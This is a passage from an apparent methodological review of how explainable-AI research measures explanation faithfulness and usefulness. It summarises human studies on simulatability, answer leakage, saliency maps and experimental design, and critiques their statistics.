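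Accuracy rose 2 points, from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Hong and Roth evaluated 100 questions of each type, so the gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. In the abstract, they describe the improvement as consistent for people as well as language models, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

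Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, much more than accuracy did. Some explanations also misled people. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and made the wrong prediction.

The results depended heavily on the type of follow-up question. Without explanations, volunteers were right 36 percent of the time when the follow-up reversed an assumption and 82 percent when it changed a word like "all". The gain from explanations ranged from 6 points for follow-ups that added context to −2 points for those GPT-3.5 wrote. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different follow-ups.

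### When an explanation gives away the answer

Answer leakage happens when an explanation reveals the output that participants are supposed to predict. If a note on a loan application reads "refused because of heavy card use", staff can predict the refusal from the first word. They will score better than the control group without learning anything about how the model works.

The simplest remedy is to test people on inputs other than the one explained, as Hase and Bansal did. In their counterfactual test, participants could have just repeated the model's original answer, so they chose edits to the input that each had a 50 percent chance of changing the model's prediction.

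For cases where participants must predict the explained output itself, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a statistical correction. A simulator, which can be a person or a trained agent, predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the average of the gains in the two groups:

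$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Here is an example with 100 explanations:

| | Number | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation too | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 78 | 37.5 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −5 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 89 | 29 |

The plain gain is 29 points, but the LAS is (37.5 − 5) / 2 = 16.25, because it gives the 20 non-leaking explanations as much total weight as the 80 leaking ones.

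With real explanations, the correction can reverse the conclusion. Hase and colleagues trained one system to explain its judgements about how pairs of sentences relate. Given these explanations, their trained agent predicted 93.7 percent of the system's outputs, but the LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the agent.

They do not treat leakage as a flaw in itself. By their estimate, explanations written by people leaked about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another. But at 97 percent, the three explanations in every hundred that don't leak determine half of the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage may overwhelm the correction. *RORA* (2024) instead detects the words that leak the answer and trains an evaluation model not to rely on them.

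An explanation can also help by supplying facts about the question, without revealing anything specific to the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes a follow-up experiment with a language model as the predictor. Step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18 points on average, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama. A study with people could check for this by giving some participants another model's explanation.

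### Prediction accuracy under the name of faithfulness

Like *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model. It introduces a method called FAX and a benchmark for testing it. FAX has a language model draft an explanation, split it into claims, and test doubtful claims by running the explained model on altered inputs. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

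The benchmark uses three models that play a survival game with different priorities, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights. A language model, the same one that FAX runs on, reads an explanation and writes five predictions of what the player would do if the game situation changed in some way. A program makes each change, runs the player and checks the prediction. The share of correct predictions is the explanation's "faithfulness". FAX scored 0.46 and the best alternative 0.20.

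This is a reasonable test of whether an explanation's implications hold, and the correct answers come from the player itself. It also closely resembles counterfactual simulation, with a language model in the participant's place. If a researcher used it as the faithfulness metric and people's accuracy at counterfactual simulation as the measure of usefulness, some correlation would be built in. A high correlation would mean that language models and people draw similar predictions from the same text, but not that people do better because the text reflects what drives the model. Kim and colleagues ran no study with people and say that one is needed.

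Kim and colleagues' results on more familiar data show how much prediction accuracy can differ from faithfulness. On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model that used no explanation tools got the highest score, 0.74. FAX scored 0.70, and guessing would give 0.5. Kim and colleagues think the language model could often guess from general knowledge how models trained on such data behave. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) likewise finds that language-model simulators can make predictions without relying on the explanations.

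*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* again uses language models as the predictors and subtracts their score without an explanation, which removes much of the benefit of general knowledge. The resulting metric, normalized gain, ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models. When explanations from other models replaced a model's own, the largest drop for any model family was from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes from information that another model could have supplied.

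### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Explanations that help people simulate an AI may not help them make better decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks using 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients and was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

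In the first experiment, 183 online participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves:

| Help available | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 46% |
| AI advice | 19 | 68% |
| AI advice with explanations | 65 | 74% |

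The correct control for the explanations is advice without explanations, and compared with that, the gain is 6 points. Compared with no help at all, the gain would be 28 points, but most of it would be due to the advice. Even with explanations, people did no better than if they had accepted every piece of advice.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals as explanations were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who saw ingredient lists. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI was right. Results from the prediction task had not suggested that similar meals would help people catch errors.

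Buçinca and colleagues think this happened because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's output, but can ignore it when making a decision. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they tested only one topic, one simulated AI and two kinds of explanation, so simulation tasks may predict decisions better in other settings. Their argument suggests that a faithful explanation could help people on a simulation task but fail to help with real decisions because people don't read it closely.

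### Satisfaction and trust

Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation is much easier than measuring their performance, but in the meal experiments, relying on their answers would have led to the wrong choice. When people made their own decisions, 63 percent preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65 percent trusted it more, although they caught fewer of its errors. When people only had to predict the AI's answers, 62 percent preferred the AI that showed similar meals.

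Hase and Bansal also found ratings uninformative. Their participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed the reasons for the model's prediction. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for census records. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings, but their gain on census records was only 0.3 points. In the leakage research, the best predictor of people's ratings was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer.

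*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people would be satisfied with explanations that had no content. Online participants were taught two chess tactics, the fork and the pin. After a mistake in practice, one group saw only the recommended move. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

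The score for each puzzle was 1 divided by the square root of (moves × seconds), so a two-move solution in 30 seconds scored 1/√60 ≈ 0.129. The average test scores were 0.129 with informative explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between informative and empty explanations was statistically significant. Without the no-explanation group, readers could have mistaken that difference for proof that informative explanations are better than none.

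Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the experiment's three groups, and neither did ratings of how well the AI explained its moves. These results don't support the abstract's statement that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality. Shymanski and colleagues do cite an earlier, small experiment with a nutrition app in which empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

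Their own result supports the narrower claim that the ratings did not pick out the explanations that taught people the most. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. The test scores are also uncertain, because the analysis dropped 163 of the 371 attempts for being unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, and those may have been the attempts where people had learned least.

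## Comparing faithfulness with usefulness

Researchers have two ways to test whether a faithfulness metric predicts usefulness. In a method comparison, they score several existing explanation methods on the metric, measure how well people do with each one, and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring methods. In a controlled experiment, they make one kind of explanation less faithful by chosen amounts, keep everything else the same, and measure how people's performance changes.

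Studies that compare explanation methods are more common than controlled experiments because the methods and metrics already exist. Comparisons of saliency maps have mostly found weak or inconsistent links between faithfulness and usefulness. These findings are limited evidence, because a comparison of three or six methods can easily miss a strong link or show one by chance. The few controlled experiments suggest that large losses of faithfulness make people worse at predicting what a model will do.

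### Six kinds of saliency map on three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest comparison, with 1,150 online participants. Each participant tried to learn how an image classifier behaves on one of three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The training pictures were biased, so the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
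- **Leaves.** The classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Most groups also saw saliency maps while studying, but not during the test, so the maps could not give away the answers. Each method had its own group of about 30 people per task. A control group saw no explanations, and another group saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture, without using the classifier. Since each person was in only one group, improvement from practice could not be mistaken for a benefit of the maps, as it could in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

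The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the control group's accuracy, combined across the three rounds. A score of 1.20 means the group made about 20 percent more correct predictions than the control group. Scores in bold are significantly better than the control group's.

| Saliency map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
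| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM, which colours broad regions, raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 62 to 82 percent, but its gain on leaves was not significant. The plain gradient, which marks the pixels whose small changes would most affect the output, did well only on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that broad maps suit a model that relies on the background, while fine-grained maps suit one that relies on leaf veins and edges.

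They then plotted usefulness against the deletion score and found no positive relationship. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third metric, μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better. The paper shows these comparisons only as plots, without correlation coefficients. The fox task adds little evidence because no method helped there, which left no benefit to predict. On the leaves task, the six scores differ little, all falling between 1.05 and 1.13. Most of the evidence against a link therefore comes from six points on the husky task.

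Methods seemed to be less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. Colin and colleagues measured this similarity by cutting out the highlighted regions and comparing them. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a reader learns that the classifier used the ears but not which features of the ears it used. The correlation between similarity and usefulness across the six methods, calculated from the published tables, is about −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. The researchers tried this idea after faithfulness and visual complexity had failed to explain the results, so it needs testing on new tasks.

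*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, cites the study as showing that maps unrelated to the model are worse than no map. The unrelated maps scored below the control on two tasks, but slightly above it on the task with leaves.

### Three more studies of saliency maps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay participants a decision task. Participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a saliency map from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. The metrics were the pointing game and two other measures of how well a saliency map overlaps with hand-drawn boxes. These metrics are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness,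 so the study is only indirect evidence on whether faithfulness predicts usefulness.

For each method, the analysis correlated each map's overlap score with the accuracy of the people who saw it, using 150 correctly labelled photographs from ImageNet and another 150 of dogs. Grad-CAM on ImageNet gave correlations of 0.15 to 0.22, depending on the metric. All the others were between −0.12 and 0.07. With 150 pictures, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.06 to 0.37, so there may be a real link, but it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy.

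The explanations also gave participants little benefit for the metrics to predict. Across all the ImageNet pictures, including ones altered to fool the classifier, participants were 72.4 percent accurate with the confidence score alone, 72.6 percent with Grad-CAM and 73.9 percent with Extremal Perturbation. On the dog pictures, the figures were 61.7, 60.6 and 56.7 percent.

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) used three attribution methods to rank the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces, then revealed only the top 5 percent, 6 percent and so on up to 60 percent. At each step, 62 online participants named the emotion or said they didn't know. The faithfulness metric, which is similar to insertion, was how well the model recognized the emotion from the same pixels.

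People did best with pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient. The model's results did not rank the methods consistently, and at some steps the plain gradient came first. The paper's full title says the two kinds of metric "are not correlated", but the paper reports no correlation coefficient. For most mask sizes, the model's results did not differ significantly between the three methods, so they can't be expected to match people's ranking. The task also measured how easily people recognize a face from fragments. Participants did not have to predict the model's output or use its advice, and there was no control group.

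In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 graduates in information and communication technology a task closer to auditing a model. Each participant saw maps from one method for twelve classes of ImageNet pictures. For each class, they looked at three pictures with their maps, estimated what percentage of that class the classifier labels correctly, and predicted which of six further pictures it would label correctly.

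| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimates (points) | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Insertion (high is good) | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (high is good) | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |

Monotonicity measures whether restoring pixels raises the model's confidence in line with their attributions. Guided Backpropagation scored best on two of the three faithfulness metrics, but people made better estimates with Grad-CAM. Whichever maps they saw, people mislabelled 37 to 40 percent of the further pictures, compared with the roughly 50 percent they would get wrong by guessing. The study had no control condition without explanations, so it is unclear whether any of the maps helped.

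Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether classes with more faithful maps got better estimates. Deletion scores showed the expected relationship for two methods. When the deletion score was 0.1 worse, estimates were 4.3 points further off for Guided Backpropagation and 2.4 points further off for LIME. But estimates were worse for LIME when insertion scores were better, and worse for Guided Backpropagation when monotonicity scores were better. The other five combinations showed no clear relationship.

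These results are less certain than their significance tests suggest. Each method had only twelve classes, and so only twelve values of each metric. The statistical model accounted for differences in participants' ability but not in how hard the classes were. If one class was easy, the roughly 55 people in a group would all tend to do well on it, and the analysis would count this as 55 separate pieces of evidence about the metric. That could easily produce significant results in both directions.

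### A positive link in text classification

The clearest positive result from a method comparison is for text. Dong Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, trained one neural network to label movie reviews as positive or negative, and another to label newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. Online workers read a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's output, whether or not that output was correct. Five workers judged each explanation, giving 15,300 judgements in total.

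The words came from LIME (using 500 or 5,000 altered copies of the text), the gradient, word omission (which deletes each word separately and measures the effect), or a random draw. The main metric, similar to deletion, was the average drop in the network's confidence as the ten top-ranked words were removed one by one.

| Highlighted words | Movies: drop in confidence | Movies: correct guesses | Newsgroups: drop in confidence | Newsgroups: correct guesses |
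|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 | 52% | 0.011 | 62% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.213 | 80% | 0.128 | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.243 | 85% | 0.139 | 76% |
| Word omission | 0.244 | 87% | 0.142 | 74% |
| Gradient | 0.244 | 85% | 0.142 | 79% |

Across the five rows, the correlation between the metric and accuracy is above 0.99 for movies and 0.97 for newsgroups. Without the random words, it falls to 0.54 for newsgroups but only to 0.97 for movies. The metric clearly separates good explanations from random ones, but it is little help in choosing among the best three.

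The link was weaker for individual explanations. Dong Nguyen correlated two deletion metrics with the share of workers who correctly guessed the network's output, separately for each combination of dataset, predicted label and true label. Of the 16 correlations, ten were significant in the expected direction, two were significant in the opposite direction, and four were not significant. The two strongest, 0.37 and 0.34, came from texts that the network had wrongly put in the negative class. Workers can often guess the output just by reading the text when the network is right, so the explanation matters more when the network is wrong.

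Both reversed correlations came from newsgroup posts. The network that classified these posts had learned to associate words like "thank" and "mail" with Christianity. In one case, the explanation highlighted such words in an email from the atheism group, and workers guessed that the network had predicted atheism. The explanation scored well on faithfulness, but the highlighted words didn't help people who were unaware of these associations.

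The network's confidence also complicates the comparison, because it affects both the deletion metrics and how easy the output is to guess. After adjusting for confidence and for whether the network was right, a score 0.1 higher on the main metric was still associated with guessing accuracy 5.4 points higher on movie reviews. All these factors together explained only 13 percent of the variation.

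Some other positive results, such as those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, don't count as evidence that faithfulness predicts usefulness, because the two are linked by definition. Hong and Roth likewise describe success at predicting a model as a special case of faithfulness.

### What three or six methods can show

Three explanation methods can be ranked in only six orders. Even if faithfulness and usefulness were unrelated, the two rankings would match perfectly one time in six and be exact opposites one time in six. A perfect match between rankings of three methods is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness are linked.

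The comparison by Kares and colleagues is easy to misread because it covers only three explanation methods. People did best with Grad-CAM, then Guided Backpropagation, then LIME. Each of the three faithfulness metrics gives this order with one neighbouring pair swapped, a rank correlation of 0.5. The paper emphasizes that the top-ranked methods differ, but the rankings agree more than they disagree. Chance alone would produce a rank correlation of at least 0.5 half the time, so the result doesn't show whether faithfulness metrics predict how much explanations help people.

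Six methods are better, but not by much. To find the uncertainty in a correlation *r* from *n* methods, statisticians usually convert it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Suppose the correlation between faithfulness and usefulness is 0.5 across six explanation methods. The Fisher transformation gives a *z* of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.58, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The result is compatible with both a moderate negative link and a nearly perfect positive one. A correlation of 0.5 would need at least 16 methods to be statistically significant.

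Unreliable measurements make this worse by pulling the observed correlation towards zero. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences and not noise. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{metric}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{human}}}$$

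If the true correlation is 0.7, and the metric and the human measure have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.7 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.38. A researcher could therefore report a weak link when the real one is strong. An observed correlation of 0.7 would be statistically significant with nine methods, but one of 0.38 would need 27.

Such reliabilities are plausible. Tomsett and colleagues found that faithfulness metrics ranked methods inconsistently from picture to picture, and *Classification Metrics* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) proposes using methods from psychological testing to check the reliability of saliency metrics. Averaging over thousands of pictures makes the metric more reliable, but averaging that much is harder in studies with people.

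In Nguyen and colleagues' study of photographs, only about two people saw each combination of picture and map. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 80 percent across pictures, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The real variance is 0.04, and having only two answers per picture adds about 0.06 of noise variance, so the reliability (the share of the total variance that is real) is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. Even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only √0.4 = 0.63 with the measured accuracy. With 20 people per picture, the reliability would be 0.87.

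A narrow range of scores also makes a link harder to detect. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 across explanations that range from random to excellent. In a study whose methods cover only half that spread, it would drop to about 0.44, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter. In the newsgroup results, removing the random words lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.54. Researchers often work with a narrow range because they tend to compare popular methods that already score fairly well.

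More methods and more participants would reduce these problems, but the methods would still differ in ways other than faithfulness. Some saliency maps are broad patches and others are scattered dots. Kares and colleagues displayed Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them. The original picture appeared just above each map, but people may still have found Grad-CAM easier to read for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Gomez and colleagues showed that deletion and insertion do not account for such differences. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how well each map compressed as an image file, and on the husky task the simplest maps were the most useful. If simple maps are less faithful, their simplicity could hide a benefit of faithfulness.

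### Making real explanations less faithful

A controlled experiment avoids these differences by changing one kind of explanation. In the same study, Dong Nguyen ran a small experiment of this kind on the gradient explanations for movie reviews, replacing two, four, six or eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones. The network, the reviews and the number of highlighted words stayed the same, and workers gave 810 judgements at each level of replacement.

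| Words replaced | Drop in confidence | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.263 | 86% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.204 | 80% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.149 | 76% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.085 | 74% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.041 | 65% |

Accuracy and the metric both fell at every step. This is the most direct evidence that a standard faithfulness metric can track usefulness, and it comes from a real model. Even the first step lowered accuracy by about 6 points, more than the roughly 4-point margin of error we would expect if the judgements were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because the same workers judged many reviews.

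The words that drive a sentiment classifier are often ones like "superb", which suggest a positive output to anyone. Replacing them with random words makes the explanation less faithful, but it also removes obvious clues to the answer. When the network had wrongly labelled a negative review as positive, accuracy at predicting its output still fell from 82 to 63 percent as the noise increased. The review's true sentiment points to the wrong answer in those cases, so recognizing it doesn't fully explain the effect.

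Other experiments have compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three, in which people classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles. Wrong explanations reduced performance in all three. But these studies measured decisions made with an AI's help, so people may have done worse because they trusted the AI too much or too little. The studies also used only two levels of faithfulness, whereas real methods differ by degrees.

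### Four levels of faithfulness

Baer and colleagues designed an experiment to fill this gap. Each of the 200 participants saw a series of wiggly curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one class A or class B. The curves were random, except that each contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) covering 30 of its 200 time points. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made the added one hard to spot.

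A coloured heatmap, designed to look like a feature attribution, showed which part of the curve mattered. It didn't show the class, so participants still had to look at the curve and work out the rule. The heatmap was centred on the added feature for one group and shifted sideways for the others, so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the feature. The colours and the amount of visual noise stayed the same.

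Participants made 20 practice predictions and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Heatmaps were visible throughout. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Faithfulness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
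| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra errors in 20 answers. They registered these tests before collecting the data.

| Change in faithfulness | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
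| 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No fall detected; 10 points or more ruled out |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Accuracy fell |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Accuracy fell |

The first step matters most in practice, because Baer and colleagues think differences of that size between real methods are plausible. The estimated drop of 6.6 points is close to the 8.1 points for the next step, but it is less certain because the scores varied more. The data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of nearly 15 points, so this inconclusive result doesn't mean that people tolerate small errors.

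Baer and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent, below which further losses of faithfulness make little difference. A simpler possibility is that accuracy declines steadily until people are close to guessing. Accuracy fell by similar amounts over the first two steps and then had little room to fall further. Testing more levels between 70 and 100 percent would help to distinguish the two explanations, and so would using an easier task on which people's accuracy stays well above 50 percent.

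Participants with fully faithful heatmaps formed two clusters, which the averages don't show. Fewer than half (23 of 51) got at least 80 percent right, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, nobody got more than 75 percent. Less faithful heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

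After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders judged whether each answer mentioned the local peaks or valleys, and initially agreed on 86.5 percent of the answers. In the fully faithful group, 12 of the 14 people who stated the right rule scored at least 80 percent. But of the 23 people who scored that high, nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to state the rule.

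At 85 percent faithfulness, 17 people stated the right rule, but only eight of them scored at least 80 percent. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the shape of the curve. They may not have understood what the heatmap was for, which greater faithfulness would not fix.

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, such as whether they understood how the AI works. The ratings correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, but averaged across the groups, none correlated with accuracy above 0.24. The correlations with accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 in the fully faithful group and mostly close to zero in the others. In the group whose explanations were 55 percent faithful, 37 percent of people said they understood the AI, although the group did little better than guessing.

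The experiment gives good evidence that faithfulness can affect how well people predict an AI, because nothing else differed between the groups. It doesn't test whether existing metrics measure faithfulness well enough to predict that effect. The curves were synthetic, and a rule assigned the labels in place of a real model. Baer and colleagues set faithfulness by shifting the heatmap, so they didn't need to estimate it with deletion or any other metric that alters the input. Real explanation methods make other kinds of error, such as spreading importance over irrelevant features, and there is no known way to convert 85 percent on this scale to a deletion score.

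The simulated AI was also always right, so an explanation faithful to the AI was correct about the task. When a real model relies on a misleading pattern, a faithful explanation may help people predict the model's output but lead them to a wrong conclusion about the world.

Finally, the experiment had no control group that saw only the curves. It therefore measures how much accuracy people lose as faithfulness falls, but not how useful the heatmaps were. If such a group had scored 50 percent, the 70 percent heatmaps would have helped slightly, but if it had scored 58 percent, they would have done harm by drawing attention to the wrong part of the curve.

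## Running the human study: procedure, participants and cost

Baer and colleagues planned their experiment carefully, but it did not settle whether 85 percent faithful explanations help people less than fully faithful ones. Participants' scores varied more than expected, so the sample was too small. A larger sample would not fix other problems, such as participants misreading the task, but many of these leave traces in the data that researchers can look for.

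### The smallest effect that matters

A hypothesis should name the people, the task and the comparison. For the lender, it might be that phone staff who see SHAP attributions will predict more of the model's decisions correctly than staff who see only the applications. The researcher then decides the smallest difference that would matter. Without that number, a non-significant result could mean either that the explanation made no real difference or that the study was too small to detect one.

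Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points as the smallest fall that would matter, and their data could not rule out a fall of that size at 85 percent faithfulness. The data could rule out a fall of 15 points, so a researcher who picked the threshold after seeing the results could have claimed that small errors do no meaningful harm. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting any data.

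### Changing only the explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, usually with a model's help. In the first experiment, four groups each had a different version of the model, which used two or eight facts about each apartment and had its formula visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

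Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. On ordinary apartments, the models' rounded predictions were identical. Differences between the four groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented it. The visible formula is a perfectly faithful explanation, and the groups that couldn't see the formula serve as no-explanation controls.

The researchers correctly predicted that people would find the visible two-feature model easiest to simulate. They also predicted that people would follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, but people did not. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were. People were worst at simulating the visible eight-feature model, doing worse even than people who saw no formula. That comparison was not preregistered, but the second experiment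 gave the same result.

The model's formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same result appeared again when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. It did not appear in a third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

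Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual, and among them they no longer found a significant difference between visible and hidden formulas.

These experiments show that a perfectly faithful explanation can help with one task and do harm on another. But they used one kind of model and apartments from one neighbourhood, and the finding about mistakes comes from very few of those apartments. Showing everyone the same apartments reduces noise, but other apartments might give a different result.

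### One condition per person or several

Each person sees only one kind of explanation in a between-subjects design and every kind in a within-subjects design. Within-subjects studies need fewer participants because differences in ability between people largely cancel out. Rong and colleagues found that about 55 percent of the studies they surveyed were between-subjects, 30 percent were within-subjects and 15 percent mixed the two.

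In a within-subjects design, people may carry what they learn from one condition into the next. Someone who works out the loan model's rule from good attributions still knows it when the bad ones appear. Researchers can detect this by varying the order between people and checking whether scores depend on which explanation came first. If they do, only the first condition each person saw allows a comparison free of this effect. Simulation studies, where the aim is to learn how a model behaves, are therefore usually safer with one condition per person.

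### Instructions and the comprehension check

Instructions should tell people what the explanation shows and what they have to predict, without hinting at which answer the researcher hopes for. Rong and colleagues recommend a written script because experimenters can pass on their expectations through tone and gestures.

A comprehension check then removes people who misunderstood. Baer and colleagues gave people two tries and assigned them to groups only after they passed. A check on a complicated explanation removes more people than a check on a simple one. If researchers assign groups before the check, the people left in the complicated explanation's group are more capable, which makes that explanation look better than it is. This bias may be present if the check removes more people from one group than from another.

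Studies normally lose some participants. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), 366 people entered the experiment through the recruitment website Prolific. Of these, 37 did not consent, 5 left during the instructions and 14 failed the check, leaving 310 to begin.

Participants can pass a check without understanding the task. Everyone in Baer and colleagues' experiment had passed, including the 23 people who described only the heatmap's coloured areas. Asking people in a small pilot to explain the task in their own words could catch such misunderstandings earlier.

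### Training with feedback, testing without it

During training, participants predict the model's output and then see the right answer. If the task is too hard, nobody improves and the study can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. A plot of accuracy over the training trials shows whether participants are improving. In Baer and colleagues' fully faithful group, average accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh of 20 trials, but it never was in the other three groups. If accuracy stays flat in a pilot even with the best explanation, the researcher should make the task easier or the training longer.

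The test leaves out the feedback so that participants stop learning from the answers. It should also contain equal numbers of each output. Otherwise, a participant who always answers "refused" would score well when most applications are refused.

The order of the questions can also distort the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the unusual apartments last in their first experiment because people trust a model less after they see it make a mistake.

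They also found a subtler problem in a pilot for the third experiment. For each apartment, people guessed the price, saw the model's prediction and then revised their guess. The first guesses should have been similar in every group, since nobody had yet seen the prediction for that apartment. But people with the visible two-feature model made first guesses closer to the prediction, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. The researchers changed the design to collect all twelve first guesses before introducing the model.

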